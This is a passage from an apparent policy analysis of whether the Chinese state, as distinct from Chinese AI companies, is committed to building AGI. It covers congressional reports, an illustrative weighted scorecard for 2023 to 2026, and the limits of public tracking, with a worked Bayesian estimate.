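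Observers can also change what they examine as the politics change. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published two years after the Manhattan Project recommendation, has technology chapters on China's use of data and on its attempt to control the "AI stack", from chips to finished models. Neither chapter title mentions AGI. The chapters' subjects are easier to document than a race to AGI, and Congress can act on them whether or not such a race exists.

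### From companies to the state

Johnson's argument is weakest where it infers the state's goals from companies' goals. Eddie Wu of Alibaba said in 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was the ultimate goal. Johnson cites this and the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model as signs that the "Party-state" now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. When the investment company Shanda hired a Tsinghua professor to start an AGI venture, Johnson saw private investors following the Party's priorities, but Shanda may simply have wanted to own a company as successful as DeepSeek.

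Observers can make the same mistake in the other direction. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that "China" is not racing, but their evidence is about the leadership and its advisers. They do not discuss the declared AGI goals of DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu. ChinaTalk is right that the question is framed around a single actor when there are many. It would be more useful to ask about the Politburo, the ministries and each leading company separately.

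American legislators have made a similar inference about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the free release of Chinese models as a deliberate national strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on them. The state does provide support, and Premier Li Qiang promised more in March. But companies have their own reasons to give models away, such as winning users who would not pay an unknown Chinese supplier. Even if the Committee is right, it is describing a strategy for gaining market share, which a state could follow without any interest in AGI.

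The Committee also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, China is doing less original research than the quality of its models suggests, and good test scores are weaker evidence of an AGI effort.

An order to a company, a grant reserved for AGI research or a controlling vote on a company's strategy would be good evidence of state commitment to AGI. State stakes in DeepSeek are weaker evidence.

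By September 2026 the experts Thompson cites were less certain than many had been a year or two earlier that China was not pursuing AGI. Thompson attributes this to Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks to DeepSeek's investors and to a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without people. This evidence concerns companies and researchers rather than the country's leaders. Matt Sheehan still held the older view that the leadership does not treat each new result as a step towards AGI.

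The disagreement has therefore narrowed. It is now hard to deny that some leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. Observers now disagree mostly about whether the state shares that goal, and whether the state's position would matter if the companies could build AGI without the state.

### An illustrative scorecard

A simple scorecard shows how much an analyst's judgement of China's commitment depends on which evidence they value most. The scores are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them. They cover AGI at the national level, not local programmes. A score of 0 means no sign of commitment, 1 means an indirect or tentative sign, and 2 means an explicit and specific commitment.

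| Test | Spring 2023 | Spring 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 1: Politburo asks officials to value general AI | 0: no AGI in the study session readout or work report | 1: five-year plan promises to explore paths |
| Leaders' attention | 1: one sentence at a Politburo meeting | 1: study session on AI, and meetings with DeepSeek's founder | 1: two major speeches by Xi that cover AI but not AGI |
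| Dedicated money | 0: no new national funding yet | 1: Bank of China pledge for the whole AI industry | 1: state investors in DeepSeek |
| Responsible body | 0: none | 0: none | 0: none |
| Concentrated computing power | 0: none | 0: many chips, but scattered | 1: plans for a 100,000-chip centre and studies of very large clusters |
| Total out of 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An analyst can compare different priorities by giving each test a percentage weight, multiplying it by half the test's score and adding up the results, so full marks on every test total 100. The next table does this with three sets of weights. The first gives every test 20%. The second, for someone who thinks Chinese policy starts with signals from the top, gives wording and attention 40% each, money 10% and the other two tests 5% each. The third, for someone who trusts only resources, gives wording and attention 5% each and the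 other three tests 30% each.

| Weighting | Spring 2023 | Spring 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Mostly signals | 40 | 25 | 47.5 |
| Mostly resources | 5 | 17.5 | 35 |

China's score for commitment to AGI fell, rose or stayed the same between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the evidence is weighted. An observer who followed leaders' statements would have seen the term disappear after a promising start, while one who followed funding would have seen the first large sums arrive. Under all three weightings, the score is highest in late 2026 but still below half the maximum.

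The scores are as open to argument as the weights. An observer who gives late 2026 a 0 for computing power, because the computing centre is planned but not yet working, would lower the resource-based result from 35 to 20, barely above spring 2025. The definition of an AGI policy matters even more. Someone who counts AI Plus as one, as Johnson does, could give late 2026 full marks for wording, attention, money and, because the NDRC leads AI Plus, a responsible body. That would raise the equally weighted result from 40 to 90.

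Observers can also reject weights altogether and require a commitment to have a responsible body, as the definition at the start of this topic does. Progress elsewhere then cannot offset a zero on that test, and China fails at all three dates. This is probably the best rule for deciding whether a firm commitment exists, but the weighted totals are more useful for noticing movement towards one.

### What public tracking cannot see

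The Party settles many important questions in internal documents that it never publishes. Military research is mostly secret, and outsiders rarely learn the terms of state funds' investments. According to the USCC, China has also systematically restricted access to economic statistics and basic company records. Hannas and colleagues add that since the 1950s the country has habitually moved sensitive research to remote regions, where foreign analysts are less likely to look.

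American officials can see some information that the public cannot, including classified annexes to the Commission's 2024 report and the House committees' 2026 report. The existence of these annexes does not show that they contain evidence of an AGI race. The Commission gave examples of its briefing subjects, including Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese surveillance from above. AGI was not among them, but the list was incomplete, so the briefings may still have covered it.

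China's silence does not prove that it is hiding something. If observers count both secrecy and openness as evidence of a programme, no observation could count against one. Lovely recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had far more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

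It is equally risky to treat silence as proof that nothing is there. Wuhan's general AI platform was public, yet specialists looking for such things missed it.

How much a fruitless search should change anyone's mind depends on how visible the programme would be. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking that there is a 10% chance of a secret national AGI programme. A very large one would need so many chips and so much electricity that it might have only a 20% chance of escaping notice. If a thorough search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%:

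(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.02

A small programme, or one still in planning, might have a 90% chance of escaping notice. Finding nothing in the same search would then lower one analyst's estimate that it exists only from 10% to about 9%, and another's from 60% to about 57%. The two could read the same documents for years and still disagree almost as much as at the start.
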